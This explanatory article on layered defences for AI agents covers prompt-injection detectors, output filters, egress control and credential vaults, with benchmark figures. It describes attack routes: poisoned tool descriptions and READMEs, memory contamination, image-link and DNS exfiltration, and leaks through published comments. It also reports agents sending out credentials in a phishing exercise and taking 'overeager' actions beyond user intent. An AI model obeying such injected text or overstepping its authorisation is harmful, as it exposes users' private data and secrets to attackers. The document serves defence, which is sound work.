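# Prompt-injection detection, output filtering and secrets vaults in a layered defence for AI agents

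## The path of an agent's request and the four controls along it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a set of tools, then carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results until the model finishes or needs a human. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent differs from a chatbot because it decides for itself how to get what the user wants.

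To be useful, agents need access to things like email, source code and customer records. They also read text that strangers can write, such as web pages and incoming mail, so a stranger can try to steer an agent by writing something it will read. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. Nobody has a complete fix for it, so companies surround their agents with four separate controls. Detectors inspect what the model reads, output filters inspect what leaves, vaults keep passwords and keys away from the model, and an access-control layer decides which tool calls may go through. Each control sits at a different point on the same path, and its position determines much of what it can and cannot do.

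In this invented example, a company uses agents through three clients. A client is the application through which a person or an automated job uses an agent. The support staff have a desktop assistant with a built-in detector. The developers have a code editor with an agent inside it and no detector. An unattended ticket bot sorts new support tickets as they arrive. All three clients reach the same code host, ticket tracker and customer database, which makes this a multi-client deployment. Customers write the tickets, so some of what these agents read comes from outside the company.

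### From message to action

Suppose a support worker asks the desktop assistant to look up which plan the customer in a ticket is paying for and post the answer on the ticket.

Before the model receives that message, the client has to find out which tools exist. Many clients do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by programs called MCP servers. One such server might give access to the ticket tracker, for instance. Here, "client" always means the whole application. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) instead calls the application the "host" and uses "client" for a connector inside it that connects to exactly one server, so a desktop assistant with three servers is one host with three clients.

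Each server answers the discovery request with a name, a description and an argument schema for every tool. The client adds these to the model's input, along with its own instructions and the user's message. Before the agent acts, the input therefore already contains text from several authors, including whoever wrote the servers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists instructions hidden in a malicious server's tool descriptions among the threats to agents.

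The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function with given arguments. In MCP, this is a short message containing the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and the arguments, here perhaps a ticket number. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" by design, meaning that the model can pick and invoke them without a person choosing each one. But the model only selects the tool and the client sends the request, so ordinary software can still block the call before it is sent.

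The request may go straight to the server or through a gateway, a service that carries all calls between clients and tools. The protocol's July 2026 version made gateways easier to build by putting the method and tool name in the headers of HTTP requests, so a gateway can authorize a call without parsing its body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same release removed protocol-level sessions. Each request now carries its own version number, client identity and list of capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it, which helps with scaling. It also means that a request for a customer record can look identical whether the agent has just read a colleague's note or a stranger's ticket, unless the client or the gateway keeps a history of what the agent has read.

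The request usually has to include a secret, a value such as an API key, password or token that shows the caller is entitled to make it. The sample request in MCP.Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a third-party explainer, has a bearer token in its authorization header. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so a thief needs nothing else. The server checks the token and may then call the outside service with a separate credential. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids forwarding the client's token to that service. A server that forwards tokens without checking them can let callers bypass controls such as rate limits, and the service may log the wrong caller.

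Some bearer tokens don't look like secrets. An MCP server that has to remember something between calls, such as the shopping basket in the specification's example, gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls. If the server does not authenticate its callers, anyone with the identifier can access the basket. Storing the company's API keys in a vault does not protect the identifier, because it has to pass through the model for the tool to work.

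The client then passes the tool's result to the model as text, an image, audio, a link to a file or structured data. The specification advises clients to pass on tool errors as well, so that the model can correct itself. In this example, the model reads the ticket, calls the customer database, reads the result and then calls the tool that posts a comment. A request can end in a reply on the support worker's screen or, as here, in a comment that people outside the company can read. Either can expose private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

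Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person should always be able to deny these calls, and clients should display a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to prevent data leaks. But no one is watching the ticket bot. Human approval can also fail when someone is watching. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

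### Why a model can take data for instructions

A direct prompt injection arrives in the user's message, while an indirect one arrives in content that the agent reads while working, such as a ticket, a web page or a file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention the distinction but call both kinds prompt injection. The distinction is still useful to a company because it determines who can attack. A direct injection has to come through someone who uses the agent, though that person may have innocently pasted in text from an attacker's website. For an indirect injection at the example company, an attacker only needs to be able to file a ticket.

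David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains the underlying weakness using a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developer meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the line as an instruction.

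Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Web developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the field's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the engine never interprets them as a command. A language model cannot enforce that separation. It receives the client's rules, the user's request and the stranger's ticket as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces into which it divides text, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or they can mark the untrusted part as data. David C regards both as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

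This argument is about what can be guaranteed, not how often a particular model falls for a particular attack. Even if a model became very hard to fool, no one might be able to promise that the next message wouldn't fool it. Attackers do seem to be trying to fool models. An article by the security vendor Sophos in SC Media cites a Google study of public web pages, which found that malicious injection attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although the article also describes the most prominent examples of the threat as research demonstrations.

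### The agent as a confused deputy

A fooled model would do much less harm if it had no authority to act. Computer security has long called this problem the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold shared computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

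The user had no right to access that file, and the compiler had no bug in the usual sense. It was acting on both its own authority and the user's, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A program like this, which can be tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it, is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass a capability instead of a bare file name. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

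An agent is in the compiler's position, but its problem is harder because it takes its requests from free text. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of whatever tools the agent has. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. The rule is attractive, but applying it strictly to the ticket bot, which reads customers' tickets all day, would leave the bot with a customer's access and no general right to search the customer database.

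(The Model Context Protocol guidance also uses "confused deputy" for a narrower flaw that involves no language model. A proxy server presents one fixed identity to an outside service for all its clients, the user's browser remembers an earlier consent, and an attacker's newly registered client gets access on the strength of it.)

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls some of the content can try to make the model fetch private data and send it out (exfiltration). The desktop assistant has all three because it can query the customer database, reads tickets, and can post comments that customers see.

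None of the tools in the example looks alarming on its own. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made this point in a March post on tool annotations, which are labels a server uses to declare, for instance, that a tool only reads. They describe a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Because users routinely mix tools from several servers, the maintainers say the risk lies in the session as a whole and cannot be captured by a label on one tool.

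Willison's test covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete records or close tickets needs neither an outward channel nor private data. The "Agents Rule of Two", which SC Media describes as a generalisation, is broader. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything externally.

### Where the controls stand

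Each of the four controls settles a different question at a different place on the path.

| Control | Place on the path | Question | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Text on its way into the model | Is this text an attack? | A judgement about wording or meaning |
| Output filter | Content on its way out of the model or agent | May this content leave? | Patterns or a judgement about content |
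| Vault and credential broker | The point where a request receives its secret | Who holds the key? | A fixed rule about who may use which secret |
| Access-control layer | Between the model's tool call and its execution | May this caller do this? | A fixed rule about identity, action and resource |

A detector is a classifier, a rule set or a second model that judges whether incoming text contains an injection. An output filter may block a message or redact part of it. Egress control, a related measure, limits the network destinations that the agent's environment may contact, regardless of content. A vault stores encrypted secrets, rotates them, and controls and logs access to them. A credential broker is a trusted component that attaches a secret to an outgoing request, so the agent never receives the secret.

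The last column of the table matters most. Detectors and many output filters make probabilistic judgements, so they are sometimes wrong, and an attacker can keep rewording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that such filters make attacks harder, because the attacker has to get past the filter as well as manipulate the model, but class them as heuristics that cannot guarantee to stop every attack. Ordinary software enforces egress limits, brokers and access rules, even when an attacker has manipulated the model. If the ticket bot has no permission to delete a repository, no wording in a ticket can grant it, provided the software that checks permissions is sound. David C wants designers to put more of their effort into safeguards of this kind, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers tell client developers to base their safety guarantees on deterministic controls.

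A perfectly enforced rule can still be insufficient. A rule that lets the desktop assistant comment on tickets will also let it post a customer's home address in a comment, because the rule covers only who is acting and on what. Telling a helpful comment from a harmful one requires judging its content, so the probabilistic controls are still needed.

Chu presents the separation between layers as a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. The survey is a single-author preprint, and the result depends heavily on the attack being localised. Its seven layers also don't match the four controls in the table. An indirect injection that ends in a data leak travels most of the path, from the ticket through the model to a tool call and a published comment, so more than one control has a chance to catch it. However, each control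 receives a different part of the attack. The detector receives the ticket's text but not the call that follows, while the access-control layer receives the call but has no record of the ticket unless it was built to keep a history.

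## Prompt-injection detection

A prompt-injection detector scores text before it reaches the model. If the score passes a threshold, other software blocks the text, holds it for review or attaches a warning. For instance, when the ticket bot fetches a new ticket, the detector scores the tracker's response. The score depends on the ticket, and sometimes on the conversation so far, but never on what the bot does next.

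### From text to verdict

Tools mostly return records, lists and confirmations in structured formats such as JSON, so text such as a customer's complaint reaches the detector surrounded by field names, dates and identifiers. The result may also be too long for the detector to read at once. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen detectors that accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. Most cut off whatever does not fit, but a few split a long result into windows, score each window and keep the highest score.

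A detector's score usually lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the default threshold. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of texts with that score are attacks, because that share also depends on how common attacks are. A team can set its own threshold by scoring a sample of ordinary tool results and choosing the value that only 1% of the scores exceed. This requires no examples of attacks, but the sample must not contain any.

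Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, sometimes nearly all of them. Liu measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with email, bank, travel and chat tools. At its default threshold, a detector called PIGuard flagged nearly three quarters of the tool results that contained an injection, along with 20% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

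Developers also choose how the system responds to a high score. Amazon's guardrail service has a block mode, which returns allow or deny, and a detect mode, which returns scores and leaves the decision to the application. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends block mode for prompt attacks, even when the match is weak. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes a wrapper for MCP servers that can quarantine a flagged response until someone has reviewed it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes the suspicious result to the model with a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In the system described in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a high score triggers a passage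 of reasoning in the agent's reply.

A false alarm does much less harm under these softer responses. If the software drops a harmless result, the agent probably can't finish its task, whereas a needless warning may only make it more careful. But a warning leaves the attacker's text in the model's context, and the model may still follow it.

### Four ways to produce the score

The simplest detectors are pattern rules, which flag known phrases or suspicious characters. Trail of Bits' wrapper replaces terminal control characters with visible placeholders, because these characters can hide text from a person but not from the model. Rules are fast, and an analyst can see why one fired. They may also catch a good share of current attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports injections on thousands of web pages, most of them generated from a fairly small set of recurring templates,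 along with many rare variants. Rules will catch few of those variants, and they will also flag harmless text that quotes a template, such as a security newsletter.

A trained classifier, usually a small language model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, can generalise beyond exact phrases. Liu tested fifteen of these classifiers on tool results from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. To get results that were certainly harmless, he replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model. He then planted attack text in the data, replayed the calls and labelled every result that changed as injected. He also tested them on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code answers containing injections.

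| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged, default threshold | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Injections caught at 1% false alarms: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
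| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. One of the harmless results it flagged, with a score of 1.00, was a message confirming that a password had been updated. A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose a detector that stops well over half of an agent's ordinary tasks. Liu cites a 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai did rely on BIPIA, using its email and table tasks, and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

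Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs shaped like the ones in its training data. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. Training on the instructions in this form didn't help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results carrying one of them and 55.8% of those carrying a new one. Horizon-Labs's training data had no detectable overlap with any of the benchmarks, but it did include structured documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Only these two detectors' developers had published enough for Liu to check, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

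The false alarms are easier to predict. Detectors that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench too, but their false alarms on ordinary prose were a poor guide to either. A company can measure the false-alarm rate on its own tool results before buying a detector. The rate also depends on configuration. The detector Sheltron accepts a label for the type of input, and correctly labelling τ-bench's results as tool results reduced its false alarms from 85.6% to 4.4%.

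Liu's paper is a single-author preprint. Its attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks, and he chose each 1% threshold on the same data he used for testing. This inflates the detection rates, so he calls them upper bounds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

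A third method uses a second language model as a judge. It can compare the tool result with the user's request, which most small classifiers never receive. Liu asked two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters whether a result was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than Horizon-Labs did. The wording of the question probably matters a lot. Liu's question was about actions, and on BIPIA one judge caught 61% of the attacks that aimed to run harmful code but 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. A judge is also slow, taking around a second per item, and because it is a language model reading the attacker's text, it may be vulnerable to injection too.

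The remaining method, a probe, scores the agent's internal state. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) takes h from the last token before the agent starts its reply. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, so only model developers and companies that host an open model can use it. Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic uses probes on tool results across many of its products.

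Probes often get near-perfect scores in tests, but these scores can be misleading. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. They then built a baseline from only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the hidden states or the wording. Injections in the benchmark appear at predictable moments and usually make the tool result longer, so a classifier can do well without recognising them. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had already raised the same concern about a single agent that works from screenshots in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*.

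To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins across six open models. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding both kinds of example to the training data and using a slightly different classifier reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on ordinary traffic, the improved probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

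That result was for applications the probe was trained on. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the improved probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. All of these results come from AgentDojo, in tests where the attackers didn't know about the probe.

For all four methods, it is also hard to define what counts as an injection. A ticket that reads "please change my billing address" is an instruction from a stranger, but acting on it may be the bot's job. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection if it contains an instruction for the agent to do something other than what the user requested, so the same sentence can be an attack in one task and ordinary input in another. Their improved probe still flagged 33% of harmless instructions meant for human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop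 to a workshop.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, argue that most benchmarks specify each task fully in the user's prompt. A defence can then score well by ignoring everything the agent reads. The researchers wrote tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds, for instance by following a configuration file, and tested eight defences of various kinds. None combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay.

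### Where to inspect

A detector checks only the inputs routed through it. AWS lists user messages, tool outputs, retrieved content, memory and messages from other agents as inputs, and says companies most often miss retrieved external content. In the example company, the support staff's desktop assistant has a built-in detector, but the company would still need to know whether the detector scans tickets or only what the staff type.

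Scanning user messages can catch direct injections, and scanning tool results can catch indirect ones. Even a trustworthy tool can return hostile text. In an example from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a GitHub connector passes malware checks and then loads a poisoned README file into the model's context. Anthropic recommends scanning the results of network-connected tools as rigorously as web pages. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a check that adds seconds to every tool call as unusable in interactive agents. Anthropic's answer is to scan with a small, fast model.

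Tool descriptions need their own check because they reach the model before it calls any tool. Trail of Bits calls an injection in a tool description "line jumping". Its wrapper records each description when a client first connects and requires a person to approve any later change, a method known as trust-on-first-use pinning. Pinning only detects changes, so a description that was malicious from the start would pass unless the reviewer or a separate scan caught it.

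Stored memory can turn one missed injection into a recurring one. If the ticket bot keeps notes about customers, an injected line that it saves from a ticket on Monday will return on Friday without the ticket. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of contamination among the main ways agents fail. Anthropic expects classifiers will increasingly have to scan saved material when a session starts. Scanning at that point also allows an improved detector to recheck text that an older one let through.

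Passing work between agents raises a similar problem. One agent may read an untrusted page and send a summary to another, which helps an attacker if the second agent trusts the summary more than it would have trusted the page. Claude Code therefore reviews a subordinate agent's whole action history before returning that agent's results, and adds a warning if it finds a problem.

### Why most alerts are false

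Suppose the three clients in the example company together receive 100,000 tool results, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, which is better than most of those in Liu's test. It flags 9 of the 10 attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless results, so fewer than 1% of its alerts point to real attacks.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

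pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of results that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, f dominates. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise about 100 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones, so around 8% would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.009%, or one harmless result in 11,000.

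The published tests are too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 1% could do that by luck. It flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 harmless results from τ-bench.

The figure of 10 attacks in 100,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool results carry an attack, which they say is higher than estimates for web pages and close to an estimate for CVs. At that rate, the detector with 1% false alarms would raise roughly 900 true alerts and 990 false ones per 100,000 results. The same product could therefore be useful on a recruiter's inbox but raise almost only false alerts on an internal wiki.

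False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless results during a task and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering the detector, the task has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. AWS warns that repeated false alarms lead teams to weaken their guardrails or switch them off.

Many systems deal with this by sending alerts from a fast first filter to a slower second check. In the example, the second check would examine about 1,009 results, taking 17 minutes of computing time at one second each. A person would find the same job tedious and could easily do it badly. Even when the second check is automated, a poor first filter makes it take much longer. At the default threshold, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool results to the second check, which would take about 88 hours, compared with 74,000 results and 21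 hours for their improved probe.

### The model's own resistance

An injection that gets past a detector can still fail, because developers train their models to resist such attacks. The best-known figures on prompt injection measure how often attacks succeed despite that training. In May 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker could learn from earlier failures. These figures don't show how often a separate detector would flag the same attacks, so they can't be used as d in the formula above.

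If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Anthropic's result is lower, but rounding may explain the difference, so the result is weak evidence that persistence gains an attacker little. A true rate of 0.055% would also round to the reported "roughly 0.1%" and would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

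The attempts aren't independent. Some targets may be nearly impossible to attack and others fairly easy, in which case many of the extra attempts go to hopeless cases and the overall success rate falls below what independence would predict. An attacker who learns from failures raises the rate. Two rounded numbers aren't enough to separate these effects. The prediction can be far off. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% on one attempt and 63% after 100, where independence would predict 99%.

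Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a July 2026 comparison in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5%, and the best model from another company was at 16.5%. The 2.0% isn't comparable with the 5–6% for Opus 4.7, which comes from a different test with more attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios run in Anthropic's own software.

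The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, but 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th attempt in a system with a graphical interface. Added safeguards reduced that to 57.1%, which suggests that a persistent attacker would still succeed more often than not. A figure from a code editor may therefore not apply to a company's desktop assistant.

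### Judging actions instead of text

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a classifier that judges what the agent is about to do. It replaces most of the approval prompts, 93% of which users accepted. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that an injection in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

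The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same input again with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On a set of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%.

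That 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed, so a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. It also covers agents taking too much initiative, not their responses to attackers. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the full system missed 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

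After a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in, or stops if no user is available.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports stronger results from August. In a study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped into their approval prompts, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

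In a third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode's safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how much those safeguards contribute.

Auto mode did worse on harder cases, missing 81% of unauthorised actions in a stress test, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary summary. The test's designers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the result shows how the classifier handles ambiguity and doesn't contradict the 17% from real use.

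### When the user delivers the attack

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague in an internal security exercise. The email looked like an ordinary request for help and came with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

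The agent received the attacker's instruction from its user. Anthropic's model-layer defences use the user's intent to tell legitimate instructions from hostile ones, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

A classifier that judges actions can avoid this problem only by ignoring the user's consent. By August, Anthropic had put data exfiltration in a category that auto mode is designed never to approve, even on request. That might stop a similar prompt, but it still depends on a classifier recognising the action. For the February case, Anthropic concluded that only limiting which files the agent can read and which addresses it can reach would work.

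After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. They added a canary, a distinctive string they could search for later, to find out whether any agent had picked up the prompt. Pattern rules are most reliable in cases like this, because the defenders wrote the pattern themselves.

Detectors are still worth keeping, mainly because their records can help investigators recognise an attack afterwards. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The credentials were valid and the permission rules allowed the action. At the example company, an investigator would find that the desktop assistant had posted a comment on a ticket, as it does all day. AWS advises companies to record the content and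 the detector's assessment whenever they block something. If the company also kept the detector's scores for the results it let through, the investigator could see that the assistant had read a suspicious ticket a minute before posting the comment.

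## Output filtering and egress control

If a malicious ticket gets past the detector and fools the desktop assistant, the attacker still has to get the stolen data out. Two kinds of check can prevent that, and vendors often sell both under one name, such as "data loss prevention". An output filter checks only the content of what the agent sends, while an egress control checks only where it is going.

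Output filters and egress controls fail in different situations. If an agent posts a customer's home address on a ticket, an egress control allows it because the ticket tracker belongs to the company, but a filter that recognises addresses might stop it. If the agent runs code that uploads an encrypted archive to an unknown server, a filter finds nothing recognisable in the archive, but an egress control can refuse the connection without inspecting the contents.

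### The exits

Data can leave an agent by many routes besides its replies. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* tells companies to inspect replies to users, messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* warns that if a company filters only the replies to users, passwords and personal data can still leak through the internal routes. The table adds several routes that lead outside the company.

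| Exit | How data can leave | What a destination check can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the user | Someone who isn't entitled to the data reads or forwards it | Nothing |
| Tool-call arguments | The tool's server receives whatever the model writes in them | The server's address |
| Links and images in a reply | The web address itself can carry data | The domain in the address |
| Pages the agent opens | The request goes to the page's owner | The domain in the address |
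| Messages to other agents | The receiving agent may have an exit that the sender lacks | Usually nothing |
| Memory writes | A later session, perhaps for another user, reads the note | Usually nothing |
| Logs | Staff, suppliers and other agents may read them | The logging service's address |
| Published comments | Anyone who can open the page can read them | The website's address |
| Network traffic from code | The code can contact a server directly | The server's address, if the control covers that kind of traffic |

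A proxy between the agent and its tools can check tool-call arguments. The one in Wazuh's *Agentic / MCP proxy* can redact secrets before they reach a third-party server. But shell commands and file writes on the user's machine don't pass through this proxy, so Wazuh monitors them in Claude Code with a separate hook.

Images in a model's reply can leak data because the client must request each image from a server to display it. If an injection gets the model to write customer data into an image's address, the server's owner receives the data as soon as the reply appears, without the user clicking anything. Ordinary links carry the same risk when an agent opens them itself. OpenAI responded to one such attack by forbidding ChatGPT to alter the addresses it opens. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a researcher at the security company Radware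 still leaked data through unaltered links, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in December 2025.

An agent that cannot send data out of a system itself may be able to do so through other agents. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni, who planted an instruction in a support ticket on the business platform ServiceNow. The agent that read the ticket called on other agents, which could read customer records and send email. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed, but it warned customers about the risk.

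When an agent's job is to publish comments, an attacker can extract secrets through those comments, leaving an egress control no unauthorised connection to block. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes an attack in which a bot reads a bug report on a code-hosting site, runs the commands suggested in it and posts the results in the same thread. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from three vendors in the vendors' own repositories and recovered secrets from Anthropic's. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, but in the final round he still recovered secrets without any outbound connection to an attacker.

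A sandbox described as having no network access may still let data out. Before a program connects to a named server, it usually looks up the server's numerical address, and the lookup is itself an outgoing message. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that researchers used these lookups to get data out of Amazon's code-running service. Amazon considered the behaviour intended and changed its documentation instead of the service. The Cloud Security Alliance says that web search and page fetching in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, bypass the product's egress controls. A buyer therefore needs to ask which traffic an egress control covers, as well as which destinations it allows.

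### How a filter recognises sensitive data

The easiest secrets to recognise are keys with a known format. Many providers issue keys that start with the same few characters and have a fixed length. *SecretSifter* (2026) describes a scanner for live web traffic with 134 rules for such formats, covering providers such as GitHub, Stripe and Anthropic. The scanner has another 52 rules for less distinctive keys, which apply only if the provider's name appears nearby. None of these rules would match a password that an employee made up.

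Another method looks for strings that seem random. It usually measures Shannon entropy, which is higher when a string uses many different characters about equally often:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum covers each distinct character. The result is in bits per character. SecretSifter's default threshold is 3.5.

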